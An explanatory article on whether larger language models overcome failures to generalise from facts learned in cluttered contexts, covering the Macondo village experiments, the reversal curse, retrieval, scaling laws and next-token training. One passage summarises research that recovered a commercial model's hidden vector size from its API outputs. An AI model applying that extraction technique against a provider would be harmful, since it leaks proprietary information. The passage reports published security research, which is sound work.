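# Does scaling up language models fix their failure to generalise from specific training contexts?

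## Language models, training contexts and the meaning of scale

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns facts such as capitals, authors and family relationships. Whether the model can later produce a fact depends partly on the training context, meaning the wording and surrounding detail in which the fact appeared. Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with an invented village in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*. They trained models on sentences such as "Sal Gougis, who used to live in Chichester, is the parent of Montgomery", then prompted them with only "Sal Gougis is the parent of". The models often gave "Montgomery" a low probability, although the training sentence contained that fact.

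Much of the progress in language models has come from making them larger and training them on more text, but Chiang and colleagues doubted that this would fix the failure. GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far more capable than the other models they tried, also failed a version of the test, and they suggested that the cause may be a fundamental limitation of language model training.

### What happens to a sentence in training

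Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training moves through a text one position at a time. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens before, and the training program checks how much probability went to the token that really follows. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the standard penalty, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. Added up over a text, the penalties make the loss:

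loss = − Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

The upright bar means "given". A procedure called gradient descent then shifts the model's parameters (the numerical weights of the network) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Next-token training repeats this cycle across the whole body of text.

The sentence about Sal Gougis adds one term to the sum for each of its tokens. The term for the child's name is −log p("Montgomery" | "Sal Gougis, who used to live in Chichester, is the parent of"). No term in the sum contains the shorter beginning, "Sal Gougis is the parent of". A network that links Montgomery to the name Sal Gougis alone can reach the same loss on the training sentence as one that links Montgomery to the name together with Chichester, but only the first will pass the test. If training does produce the first network, the cause must be something other than the loss on that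 sentence, such as other text or the way large networks happen to learn.

Experimenters usually report results as a log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. Zero means certainty, and lower is worse. Raising e (about 2.718) to the log-likelihood turns it back into a probability, so −2 corresponds to about 14% and −4 to about 2%. For villagers with a single child, the version of GPT-2 XL that Chiang and colleagues trained finished at an average of −1.02 on the short sentences. It therefore typically gave the right name a probability of about 36%, compared with 100% for perfect recall. This is not the share of names that the model got right, because very low probabilities weigh heavily in an average of logarithms.

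### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the prompt

A language model can be given a sentence in pretraining, in fine-tuning or in a prompt. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model trains on text that now often runs to trillions of tokens, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes. Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In its simplest form it uses the same loss as pretraining, and Jurafsky and Martin compare it to adding the new data to the end of the pretraining data. A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. The model uses a sentence in the prompt in-context, without any change to its weights.

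Nearly all the controlled experiments on this subject use fine-tuning. A researcher who invents Sal Gougis can be fairly sure that the facts were not in the model's earlier training data, and can choose exactly which contexts they appear in. Doing the same in pretraining means paying for a pretraining run. But it is less certain what fine-tuning experiments measure, because facts learned from a few thousand odd sentences after pretraining may not behave like facts learned among trillions of other tokens during pretraining.

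In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sets of invented facts, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. The model generally handled rearrangements and simple deductions better when the facts were in the prompt, though the advantage was minimal on the hardest of the tests. So a model can fail to draw a conclusion from a sentence it was trained on, even if it can draw that conclusion when the same sentence is in the prompt. Poor reading comprehension is therefore an unlikely explanation for the Sal Gougis failure.

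### Three quantities called scale

"Scaling up" can mean more parameters, more training data or more computation. Van Duijn and colleagues give a rule of thumb for estimating computation from the other two, which is that training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per training token. Applying it to some of the models they list shows that the three quantities do not increase in step.

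| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |

GPT-3 has more than twenty times as many parameters as LLaMA-3 8B, but LLaMA-3 8B was trained on fifty times as much text, using over twice the computation. Which model is larger depends on whether scale means parameters, training text or computation.

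Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the quantities by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the average loss per token with a formula in the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The middle term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the last is the loss added by having too little data. For Gopher, a model from DeepMind, the middle term is about 0.05 and the last about 0.25. Adding parameters without limit would therefore lower Gopher's loss by at most 0.05 and leave the much larger loss from limited data unchanged. The same researchers built Chinchilla with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, more than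 four times the text and about the same computation. Its terms are 0.08 and 0.16, so its predicted loss is lower than Gopher's, and it did better across a large range of tasks.

A test that varies one kind of scale therefore gives little evidence about the others. If adding parameters brings no improvement, the only reason may be that the model had too little data. Average loss is also different from recall of a particular fact. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained models of four designs, each at roughly 200 million and roughly 400 million parameters, on the same five billion or so tokens of Wikipedia. They estimated how often each tested fact occurred in the text. The larger model of each design scored 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points higher on facts with fewer than 1,024 occurrences, but there was no consistent gain on more frequent facts. This is decent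 evidence that adding parameters alone helps with rare facts, within a narrow range of small models. It doesn't show what effect ten times as much text would have had.

For facts like Montgomery's parentage, another relevant quantity is the number of different contexts in which each fact appears. Adding parameters doesn't change this number, and adding data raises it only if the new text restates the old facts. Chiang and colleagues moved from a small GPT-2 to GPT-2 XL but kept the villagers' sentences the same, so their comparison provides evidence about the effect of model size but very little about the effect of richer training text.

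### Over-specification and two relatives

Chiang and colleagues call the condition behind the failure over-specification: the text before a prediction contains detail that has no bearing on what should follow. Their everyday example is a sentence in which the speaker leaves a party drunk and driving is therefore dangerous. The danger comes from the drunkenness and not from leaving the party, so an ideal model would predict the same ending without the clause about the party. In terms of probabilities, the condition is

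p(ending | cause and detail) = p(ending | cause)

Ordinary text rarely fits this equation exactly. Someone leaving a party is about to travel, so the clause makes a remark about driving more likely, even though it has nothing to do with the danger. A detail can therefore be causally irrelevant but statistically relevant, and a model trained on prediction has direct access only to the statistics. The invented village mostly avoids this problem because a random draw decided who used to live in Chichester. But if only one training sentence pairs Chichester with Montgomery, the town predicts the child very well within the training data, and the model cannot tell from that one sentence that the town was assigned at random.

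Two other failures look similar to this one but are distinct. One comes from a change of order. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave that name to the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to produce A when asked about B. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) repeats an example from that paper's data: a model learns that "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and then, given the film, is no more likely to produce the director's name than random words. This test requires a prediction in a direction that training never covered, because Daphne Barrington's name was never a prediction target after the title of the film. In the over-specification example, Montgomery's name was a target after the parent's name, with some clutter in between, so the test asks for a familiar prediction with less context.

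The other related problem is a change of wording. A model may complete an unfinished sentence correctly but miss the same fact when the request takes another form, such as a question or a list entry. In one of their datasets, Lampinen and colleagues tested wording and order separately, with one set of test items that rephrased the trained facts in the same direction and another that reversed them. Compared with fine-tuning, placing the facts in the prompt improved results somewhat on the rephrased items and more dramatically on the reversed ones. Real questions tend to mix all of these changes. Someone who asks "Who is Montgomery's father or mother?" has left out Chichester, reversed the relation and switched from a statement to a question, so a wrong answer would not show which change caused the error.

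### Why rare facts are the hard case

This problem hardly arises for well-known facts. The capital of France appears in so many sentences, with such varied details, that the fact is all they have in common. But in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe knowledge in web-scale text as very unevenly distributed, with most of it appearing infrequently, and find that failures on this rarer knowledge have persisted while average performance improved. A private person's parentage, for example, might appear only in one obituary, alongside a home town, an employer and a year of marriage, leaving a model no other context to help it separate the fact from those details.

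In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) expect that if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining will give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, where no pattern helps a model tell true from false, and it does not depend on next-token prediction. Over-specification is a further, separate problem. A model can have a fact stored in its weights and still produce it only when the prompt also includes the person's home town and employer.

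Collecting more text helps only to a limited extent. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few items account for a large share of occurrences and most items are rare. A larger collection repeats some old facts in new contexts, but it also adds new facts that appear only once. The same reasoning should apply to over-specification, although their evidence is about reversal. Models still struggle with rare facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that the leading models increasingly agree on common factual questions, and uses little-mentioned facts as a harder test of what a model has stored.

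### Three views of the failure

Researchers have offered three broad accounts of what would fix this failure to generalise. The first is that the training objective must change, because next-token training scores each prediction given all the text before it and so ties facts to their contexts at any model size. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse (2023)* supports this indirectly with evidence that the training objective strongly affects how badly models fail on reversed facts. The second account is that larger models do better because they learn more from the same few mentions of a fact, as the results of Christoph and colleagues on rare facts suggest. The third is that generalisation depends on the variety of the training data. Lampinen and colleagues provide evidence for this, having improved generalisation in the same model by adding rephrasings and inferences to its fine-tuning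 data.

These accounts overlap, and someone could hold a mixture of them. They part on four questions:

- Do the failures shrink as models grow? Steady improvement from parameters alone, with the data unchanged, would be awkward for anyone who thinks the objective sets a hard limit.
- Is the knowledge missing from the weights, or stored there and out of reach of a short prompt? Stored knowledge might need only a better way of asking.
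- Does changing the training objective remove the failure? If it does so on identical data, then variety cannot be the whole story.
- Do fine-tuning tests predict what large pretrained models do? If they do not, the Sal Gougis result may say more about fine-tuning than about language models in general.

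## The over-specification tests, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5-turbo

The Sal Gougis experiment grew out of a puzzle about retrieval. A language model's predictions improve when it can look up similar passages in a store of text, even when the store holds only the model's own training data. The model has already trained on those passages, so looking them up should help little. Chiang and colleagues wanted to know what ordinary training was failing to extract. They posted their work in November 2023 and published the final version in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

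### Looking up the training data

The lookup method is the kNN-LM (k-nearest-neighbour language model). A program first runs the trained model over its training text. At each position, it saves the vector (list of numbers) that represents the text so far, paired with the token that came next. For example, it pairs the vector for "Sal Gougis, who used to live in Chichester, is the parent of" with the token "Montgomery".

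Given a new prompt, the program computes the prompt's vector and finds the k saved vectors closest to it. The next tokens of these neighbours form a probability distribution, in which closer neighbours count for more:

p_kNN(w) ∝ Σ exp(−distance), summed over the neighbours whose next token is w

The program then mixes this distribution with the model's own prediction:

p(w) = (1 − λ) · p_LM(w) + λ · p_kNN(w)

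The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Chiang and colleagues used 1,024 neighbours and a λ of 0.25 on ordinary text. Suppose the plain model gives "Montgomery" a probability of 2%, and every retrieved neighbour points to Montgomery. The mixed probability is then 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 100%, or 26.5%.

Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, had already tried to explain the gain. They measured it in perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Their 268-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 21.75 on Wikipedia text. Adding retrieval from its own training data (nearly 150 million tokens) lowered it to about 19.2.

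Much of the improvement did not need retrieval. The kNN-LM searches with a vector from slightly earlier in the network than the one the model uses for its own prediction. Xu and colleagues recovered about 55% of the gain by training a small extra output layer on that earlier vector and mixing its predictions with the model's. They also found that an approximate search worked better than an exact one, possibly because small errors keep the system from overfitting to individual passages. Mixing the model with a copy that they had deliberately overfitted to the training text brought no improvement, so better memorisation did not explain the gain.

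Xu and colleagues also tried retrieval on pretrained models of several sizes, and the gain shrank as the models grew. Retrieval lowered perplexity by 3.41 points for a model with 82 million parameters, 2.29 at 117 million, 1.18 at 345 million and 0.80 at 774 million. The relative gain fell from 19% to 8%. This suggests that larger models have less of whatever problem retrieval fixes, but it is weak evidence about over-specification because average perplexity on Wikipedia text mixes many kinds of error.

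### Ruling out the softmax bottleneck

The plain model's last layer was one possible reason it predicted worse than the kNN-LM. That layer multiplies a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers by a large matrix to get a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. A thousand numbers cannot control tens of thousands of scores independently, so the model cannot produce some probability distributions, whatever its earlier layers do. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. If the kNN-LM's better predictions were among the distributions the plain model cannot produce, the plain model could never match them.

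Chiang and colleagues tested this directly. They trained a 16-layer model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then froze its last layer. At each position they searched for the input vector z that would make the layer's output as close as possible to the kNN-LM's:

z* = argmin KL( softmax(Wz) ‖ p_kNN-LM )

Here W is the frozen matrix and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The plain model had a perplexity of 20.13 and the kNN-LM 16.92. The imitation reached 16.70, whereas it should have stayed near 20 if the bottleneck were to blame. The last layer can therefore express the better predictions, but ordinary training does not lead the earlier layers to supply the right vector.

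The November 2023 version of the paper partly attributed the failure to the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network just before the last layer. When Chiang and colleagues ran the same search through the MLP as well, it stalled at 20.11. They also found that a model without the MLP memorised the villagers' children faster over the first 4,000 training steps. But the search no longer stalled when they made larger adjustments at each step, and an appendix to the final version describes the "MLP hurdle" as only a potential problem.

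### The village of Macondo

Neither the last layer nor poor memorisation explained the gain, so Chiang and colleagues looked for situations in which a model memorises its training text but fails to generalise from it. They chose over-specification and built a dataset, Macondo, to test it.

Macondo has 500 villagers, 100 for each family size from one child to five. This gives 1,500 parent-child pairs, and there are 1,500 training sentences. Each sentence gives a villager's full name, then a description, then the name of one of their children, which is always a single token. The description is based on a randomly chosen attribute: year or city of birth, a former home, a friend, a university, a year of marriage or a former employer. The test sentences are the same except that they leave out the description.

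When a villager has several children, several answers are correct, so even a perfect model cannot predict which one comes next and does best by dividing its probability evenly among them. For a family of n children, the ideal log-likelihood is −ln n, which is 0 for one child, −0.69 for two and −1.61 for five.

### Results for GPT-2 XL

The most detailed results are for OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned it for 50 passes through the data, four sentences at a time, so one pass took 375 steps. The scores below are averages over five runs.

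| Children | Log-likelihood, 4,000 steps | As probability | Ideal probability | Log-likelihood, 16,000 steps | As probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.93 | 39% | 100% | −1.02 | 36% |
| 2 | −2.59 | 7.5% | 50% | −3.67 | 2.5% |
| 3 | −3.27 | 3.8% | 33% | −4.34 | 1.3% |
| 4 | −3.46 | 3.1% | 25% | −4.17 | 1.5% |
| 5 | −3.63 | 2.7% | 20% | −4.29 | 1.4% |

These scores are poor, but GPT-2 XL had learned to link parents to their children, and the short prompt brought out the link only weakly. Before fine-tuning, the model's average log-likelihood was −10.75, or about one chance in 47,000, which is close to a random guess among all the tokens in its vocabulary. A model that had learned the names of the village's children, but not whose children they were, would give each name about one chance in 1,500. Even the 2.7% for five-child families is about forty times higher than that.

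Nearly all of the increase in the shortfall comes between one-child and two-child families. At 4,000 steps, the model reached 39% of the ideal probability for one-child families, 15% for two-child families, and between 11% and 13% for the rest.

The overall average peaked at 4,000 steps, when the model had seen each sentence about eleven times. Further training lowered it from −2.78 to −3.50 by 16,000 steps, or from about 6% to 3%. The score for one-child families fell by only 0.09, while the scores for two-child and three-child families each fell by more than 1.

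Averages of logarithms can also mislead. The one-child score of −0.93 might mean that the model gave every child a probability near 39%, or that it was almost certain of the right name for 80 villagers and gave it a 1% chance for the other 20. In larger families, a low score could come from favouring one sibling instead of from failing to recall either. If the model gave one of two siblings a probability of 90% and the other 0.6%, the average log-likelihood would be about −2.6, practically the same as the reported score, although the model would nearly always complete the sentence with a correct name. One-child families are a cleaner test because this explanation can't apply to them.

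### The other models

Chiang and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, and on Mistral 7B, a more capable model with about 7 billion. They present both results as curves without exact figures. GPT-2 small fell well short of the ideal, and they describe Mistral's results as qualitatively similar. They also trained Mistral differently, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. Mistral's training ran for 30 passes through the data in batches of 128 sentences, which came to only about 350 steps.

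For GPT-3.5-turbo, Chiang and colleagues had to rewrite the data as conversations, because OpenAI had built the model for chat. A typical training question in this version, Macondo-Conv, is "Who is the child of Sal Gougis, the one who married in 2019?", and the answer is a single name. The test question is just "Who is the child of Sal Gougis?" Each dataset has 125 villagers with two children each, and Chiang and colleagues used five such datasets to fine-tune version 0613 of the model.

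Chiang and colleagues report the outcome only as a curve of test loss during fine-tuning, alongside a comparison run trained on the test questions themselves. The comparison run shows how well the model can do when the training and test questions match, which makes it unlikely that the fine-tuning was too weak for the model to learn the names. The run with descriptions did much worse. Their conference poster describes the result as "still far from perfect", and in the paper they take it as a sign that a larger model alone will not solve the problem.

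| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuning | Test data | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 50 passes | 500 villagers, 1–5 children | Curve |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 50 passes | 500 villagers, 1–5 children | Curve and figures |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | LoRA, 30 passes | 500 villagers, 1–5 children | Curve |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Undisclosed | Through OpenAI | 125 villagers, 2 children | Loss curve |

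### What retrieval and a small network recover

Retrieval helped a little on Macondo. At 4,000 steps it raised GPT-2 XL's average from −2.78 to −2.47, or from about 6% to 8.5%. At 16,000 steps the average was −3.17 with retrieval and −3.50 without it. Chiang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, which is true of the averages. Of the 45 individual scores, one for each family size at nine points in training, retrieval improved 41, left one unchanged and lowered three. One of those three was for one-child families at 4,000 steps, where the model scored 0.16 higher without retrieval.

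Chiang and colleagues got better results by training a small MLP with one hidden layer on the saved pairs of vectors and next tokens, instead of searching them. On Macondo, the plain model had a perplexity of 19.66, the kNN-LM 17.69 and the model with the added MLP 10.76. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 5%, 6% and 9% for the right name. A perfect model would have a perplexity of roughly 3, or a probability of about 33%, so most of the gap remained. The MLP also took up only 4% of the storage space of the saved pairs.

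This result is small but interesting, because the network was trained on the same over-specified sentences with the same next tokens as targets. It had no extra facts and never saw a sentence without a description. The vectors that the model had already learned to compute must therefore have contained some of the link between a villager and a child, and the model's own final layers were making poor use of it.

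Retrieval also has limits outside this test. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) reports that kNN-LMs do well on tasks that depend mainly on memory but poorly on tasks that require combining several pieces of information, even with perfect retrieval.

### Is the description really irrelevant?

Macondo's descriptions have no causal connection with the children's names, but in the training data it is reasonable to use them to predict which child comes next. There are 1,500 sentences for 1,500 parent-child pairs, so each child seems to appear exactly once, with one description. For example, the sentence about Bethanne Renneisen's child Bryant mentions a university, and the sentence about Bryant's sibling Hayward mentions a former employer.

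If a model ignores the description and divides its probability evenly between two siblings, its loss on each child's name is 0.69. It can bring that close to zero by learning which description goes with which child, and gradient descent will push it to do so. In a one-child family, the model can bring the loss to zero from the parent's name alone, without using the description.

The attribute is chosen at random, so siblings sometimes share a description. If the choice is independent for each sentence, any two siblings have about a one in six or seven chance of sharing a description, and in five-child families about half the children will share one with at least one sibling. Even in those larger families, the description narrows down which child is meant.

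GPT-2 XL's scores fit this account fairly well. The big drop comes between one child and two, where the description starts to be useful. The later decline is also concentrated in the larger families, as expected if the model was gradually learning to rely on the descriptions. This doesn't prove the account, since growing overconfidence in one sibling could produce a similar decline. Still, the scores for larger families are poor evidence that models cannot ignore useless detail, because the detail was useful in those families.

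This objection does not apply to the one-child result, because the training loss did not require the model to use the description. GPT-2 XL still gave the right name a typical probability of only 39%. However, the data did not show that the description was irrelevant either, since each child appeared in only one sentence. Other researchers have tried to fix the problem by changing the data, for example by adding sentences that pair the same child with other descriptions.

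The design is defensible. A person who reads "Sal Gougis, who used to live in Chichester, is the parent of Montgomery" can tell from the commas and the word "who" that the clause is an aside, without needing a second sentence. A model pretrained on billions of words has seen this construction many times, so it is fair to test whether it can do the same. Stating each fact only once, surrounded by incidental detail, also fairly imitates how rare facts appear in real text.

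The defence works less well for GPT-3.5-turbo. All the villagers in its test had two children, so it had no one-child case. The question is also ambiguous, because in "Who is the child of Sal Gougis, the one who married in 2019?" the last phrase can describe the child as easily as the parent. If the parent has two children, the phrase seems to pick out one of them. A model that read the question this way would be right to let its answer depend on the phrase and to be unsure without it.

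### Was GPT-3.5-turbo the largest model?

The argument that scale does not fix the failure depends on treating the four models as a series of increasing size. Only GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL come from the same family and were fine-tuned the same way. Mistral 7B differs from them in design, pretraining data and fine-tuning method. GPT-3.5-turbo differs in all of these and was also given a different test, and its size is not public.

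The November 2023 version of the paper lists GPT-3.5-turbo as having 175 billion parameters, the same as the original GPT-3. Later evidence suggests it is much smaller. Outsiders can estimate a model's size by using the softmax bottleneck. If a model's last layer works from a vector of d numbers, its outputs can vary in only d independent directions, so someone who collects enough outputs can work out d.

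In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 sets of next-token probabilities from GPT-3.5-turbo. They counted between 4,600 and 4,650 directions but estimated the true number at 4,096, because vector sizes are usually powers of two and errors in the data can only raise the count. Most known models with vectors of that size have around 7 billion parameters. They therefore think GPT-3.5-turbo probably uses about 7 billion parameters for each token, although its total could be much higher if it activates only some of them at a time.

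They measured version 0125, which was released after the version that Chiang and colleagues used. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two releases. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes a similar attack on two other versions. OpenAI confirmed that the recovered vector size was correct but asked the researchers not to publish it.

If version 0613 was similar to the one that Finlayson and colleagues measured, GPT-3.5-turbo may use few or no more parameters for each token than Mistral 7B. Its failure would still show that a capable commercial model has trouble with this kind of test, but not what happens at 175 billion parameters.

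### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Macondo on a newer model. The GPT-3.5-turbo experiment can no longer be repeated as it was. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, version 0613 shut down on 13 September 2024, and the remaining fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models were scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI is also closing self-serve fine-tuning to existing customers in January 2027, so any new attempt will probably need models with public weights.

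A similar later study of request forms, *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), reports that fine-tuning on new facts prepares a model to retrieve them only in the form in which it learned them. Macondo isolates a different change by keeping the form of the sentence fixed and removing a detail.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest equivalent to an over-specification test on newer models in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*. They trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on short passages containing several facts, many of them false so that the models could not already know them. In one passage, for example, the Polish activist Marek Edelman works in London. They then asked about each fact separately. The later a fact came in its passage, the worse the models did. Scores dropped by up to 38% on a measure of similarity in meaning and up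 to 56% on a measure of matching words.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether facts near the end of a passage are simply harder to learn. They put the preceding part of the passage before the question, after checking that it did not contain the answer, and the probability of the correct answer almost recovered. The models had learned the later facts, but needed the original lead-in to produce them. This is good evidence that the failure is not limited to GPT-2 or to text about invented villagers. However, the two models are about as large as Mistral 7B, so the experiment extends the finding to newer models more than to larger ones. The lead-in can also supply relevant information, such as who "he" or "she" is in a later sentence.

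Zhou and colleagues also proved that a single training step can cause the failure in a very simplified model. In their setting two tokens receive almost all of the model's attention. One is relevant, like a villager's name, and the other is context, like Chichester. Let δ be the attention on the context divided by the attention on the name, and let η be the size of the training step. The name already has an older association, which competes with the new answer. After the step, the scores are approximately:

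| | New answer | Older association |
|---|---|---|
| With the context | η | 1 / (1 + δ²) |
| Without the context | η / √(1 + δ²) | 1 / √(1 + δ²) |

The model gives the answer with the higher score. If the step η lies between 1/(1 + δ²) and 1, the model gives the new answer when the context is present and returns to the older association when it is missing. For example, with equal attention on both tokens (δ = 1) and η = 0.8, the new answer scores 0.80 and the older one 0.50 with the context, but without it the new answer scores 0.57 and the older one 0.71.

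The training step strengthens the links from both tokens at once, so neither link is strong enough alone. But this result depends on the chosen strengths. In the same formulas, a step larger than 1 would let the new answer win in both cases. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge they do not know whether many steps would make the problem better or worse. GPT-2 XL took thousands of steps, and after step 4,000 its scores for one-child families stayed roughly level while its scores for larger families fell.

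## The view that next-token training is the limit

Chiang and colleagues took GPT-3.5-turbo's failure as a sign of "a fundamental limitation of LM training". Elsewhere in the paper they say only that it may be one. The idea does not have to rest on a single model's test loss, though. In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. Language models of very different sizes fail in much the same way.
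2. All of them learned by next-token training.
3. The loss in next-token training depends only on predictions in contexts that occur in the training text.
4. A model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss and still predict badly in other contexts.
5. Extra parameters help a model lower the loss, but they do not change what the loss measures. Larger models will therefore go on failing.

The third step is true by definition, and the fourth follows from it. Support for the first step is weak for Macondo, where GPT-3.5-turbo may be no larger than Mistral 7B, but stronger for the reversal curse, where Berglund and colleagues saw no improvement between GPT-3 models with 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The argument depends mostly on the last step. If that step holds, we can know the result for a model a thousand times larger without testing it.

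### The myopic update

Berglund and colleagues suggested why a training step on "A is B" might not help a model with "B is A". Suppose the model is training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Given the name, it assigns a probability to the title. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to make the title more probable after the name. This may change the vectors that the model computes for "Daphne Barrington" so that they carry information about the film.

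The size and direction of the training step depend only on the probability of the film given Daphne Barrington's name. It would make sense for the same step to also make her name more likely given the film, but the calculation doesn't account for someone later asking who directed it. Berglund and colleagues call the update myopic for this reason.

A very simple model shows the argument at its strongest. Let the model be a table of scores, in which W[x, y] is the score for y coming after x, and let softmax turn each row into probabilities. One training step of size η on the pair A, B makes these changes:

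- W[A, B] rises by η · (1 − p(B | A))
- W[A, y] falls by η · p(y | A), for every other y

Only row A changes, so the score for A coming after B, which is in row B, stays the same. Making the table larger adds rows and columns but never connects the two entries, so in this model the reversal curse is complete at every size.

Real networks share parameters across pairs rather than keeping a separate entry for each one. Suppose the model stores one vector for each item and uses the dot product of two vectors as the score for one following the other. The score for B after A then equals the score for A after B, so a training step that raises one also raises the other. The model learns the reversed fact even though the data and the loss are unchanged. The myopic argument therefore shows that next-token training does not directly train the model on the reversed fact, but whether the model learns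 it anyway depends on how the network shares its parameters.

In a footnote, Berglund and colleagues say that their argument does not rule out a model that learns, from experience with many facts, to store each fact in both directions at once. Ordinary text often gives the same fact in both orders, so a model that did this would predict later text better. They tried to encourage it by adding 30 invented facts in both orders to the fine-tuning data, but the models still failed to reverse the other facts. Thirty facts is not many, although the models had presumably seen the same pattern many times in pretraining.

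The argument also applies to over-specification. In the score table, "Sal Gougis, who used to live in Chichester, is the parent of" and "Sal Gougis is the parent of" would be separate rows. Training on the long version would not change the short one, because the loss has no term for it.

Fine-tuning on the long sentences raised GPT-2 XL's typical probability for an only child on the short sentences from about one in 54,000 to 39%. Berglund and colleagues found no detectable rise on reversed facts. The loss has no term for the test sentence in either case, so the missing term cannot explain why generalisation partly succeeds on the short sentences but mostly fails on reversed facts.

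The fifth step also rules out generalisation that models already show. Nearly every prompt people give a language model is new, so the training loss had no term for it either. If models could learn only what the loss measures, they would fail on all of these prompts. To defend the argument, one has to add that certain kinds of generalisation do not arise from shared parameters at any model size, which the definition of the loss does not establish.

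### A shortcut in place of a plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, make a different case against next-token training. They examine tasks where the loss does distinguish the right solution from the wrong one, but training still arrives at the wrong one.

When a model trains on a written answer, it predicts each token given the correct earlier part of the answer, even if its own predictions would have been different. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the correct earlier part can reveal so much that the model learns a shortcut for predicting the rest. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

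They demonstrate it with the path-star task. A path-star graph has several separate paths leading out of a start node. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order and names the start node and a goal, which is the end of one path. The model has to write out the path from start to goal.

Take a small graph with two paths, 4→7→2→9 and 4→1→8→5. The start is 4 and the goal is 9, so the correct answer is 4, 7, 2, 9. In training, the model makes these predictions:

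| Correct answer so far | Next node | Edges leaving the last node |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 4→7 and 4→1 |
| 4, 7 | 2 | 7→2 |
| 4, 7, 2 | 9 | 2→9 |

The last two predictions are easy because the model only has to find the one edge that leaves the node it has just read. Only the first prediction needs a plan, since two edges leave node 4. The simplest way to choose between them is to work backwards from the goal, from 9 to 2 to 7 to 4.

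A model that follows edges and guesses the first node has a loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) on this answer, while a model that works backwards has a loss of zero, so the objective does favour working backwards. But this is difficult to learn, because once the model has learned to follow edges, the later nodes no longer provide any training signal, and it must learn the whole backward search from the first node alone.

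If the path takes l steps and the model has C candidate operations for each step, this search has C^l possible combinations, or 100,000 for five steps with 10 candidates each. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a combination with one wrong step does no better than one with every step wrong. Their formal result is that learning takes time exponential in l, under assumptions that they list along with several exceptions.

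They trained three models on 200,000 graphs each: GPT-Mini, a small transformer trained from scratch; GPT-2 Large, a pretrained transformer; and Mamba, which has a different design. They also tried what they call teacherless training, which replaces the correct beginning of the answer with meaningless placeholder tokens, so the model must predict the whole path from the prompt. The table gives the percentage of new graphs solved, for paths of five nodes.

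| Training | Model | 2 paths | 5 paths | 10 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of path | None | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Standard | GPT-Mini | 49.8 | 19.1 | 8.1 |
| Standard | GPT-2 Large | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| Standard | Mamba | 48.5 | 20.2 | 9.3 |
| Teacherless | GPT-Mini | 99.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacherless | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| Teacherless | Mamba | 0 | 0 | 0 |

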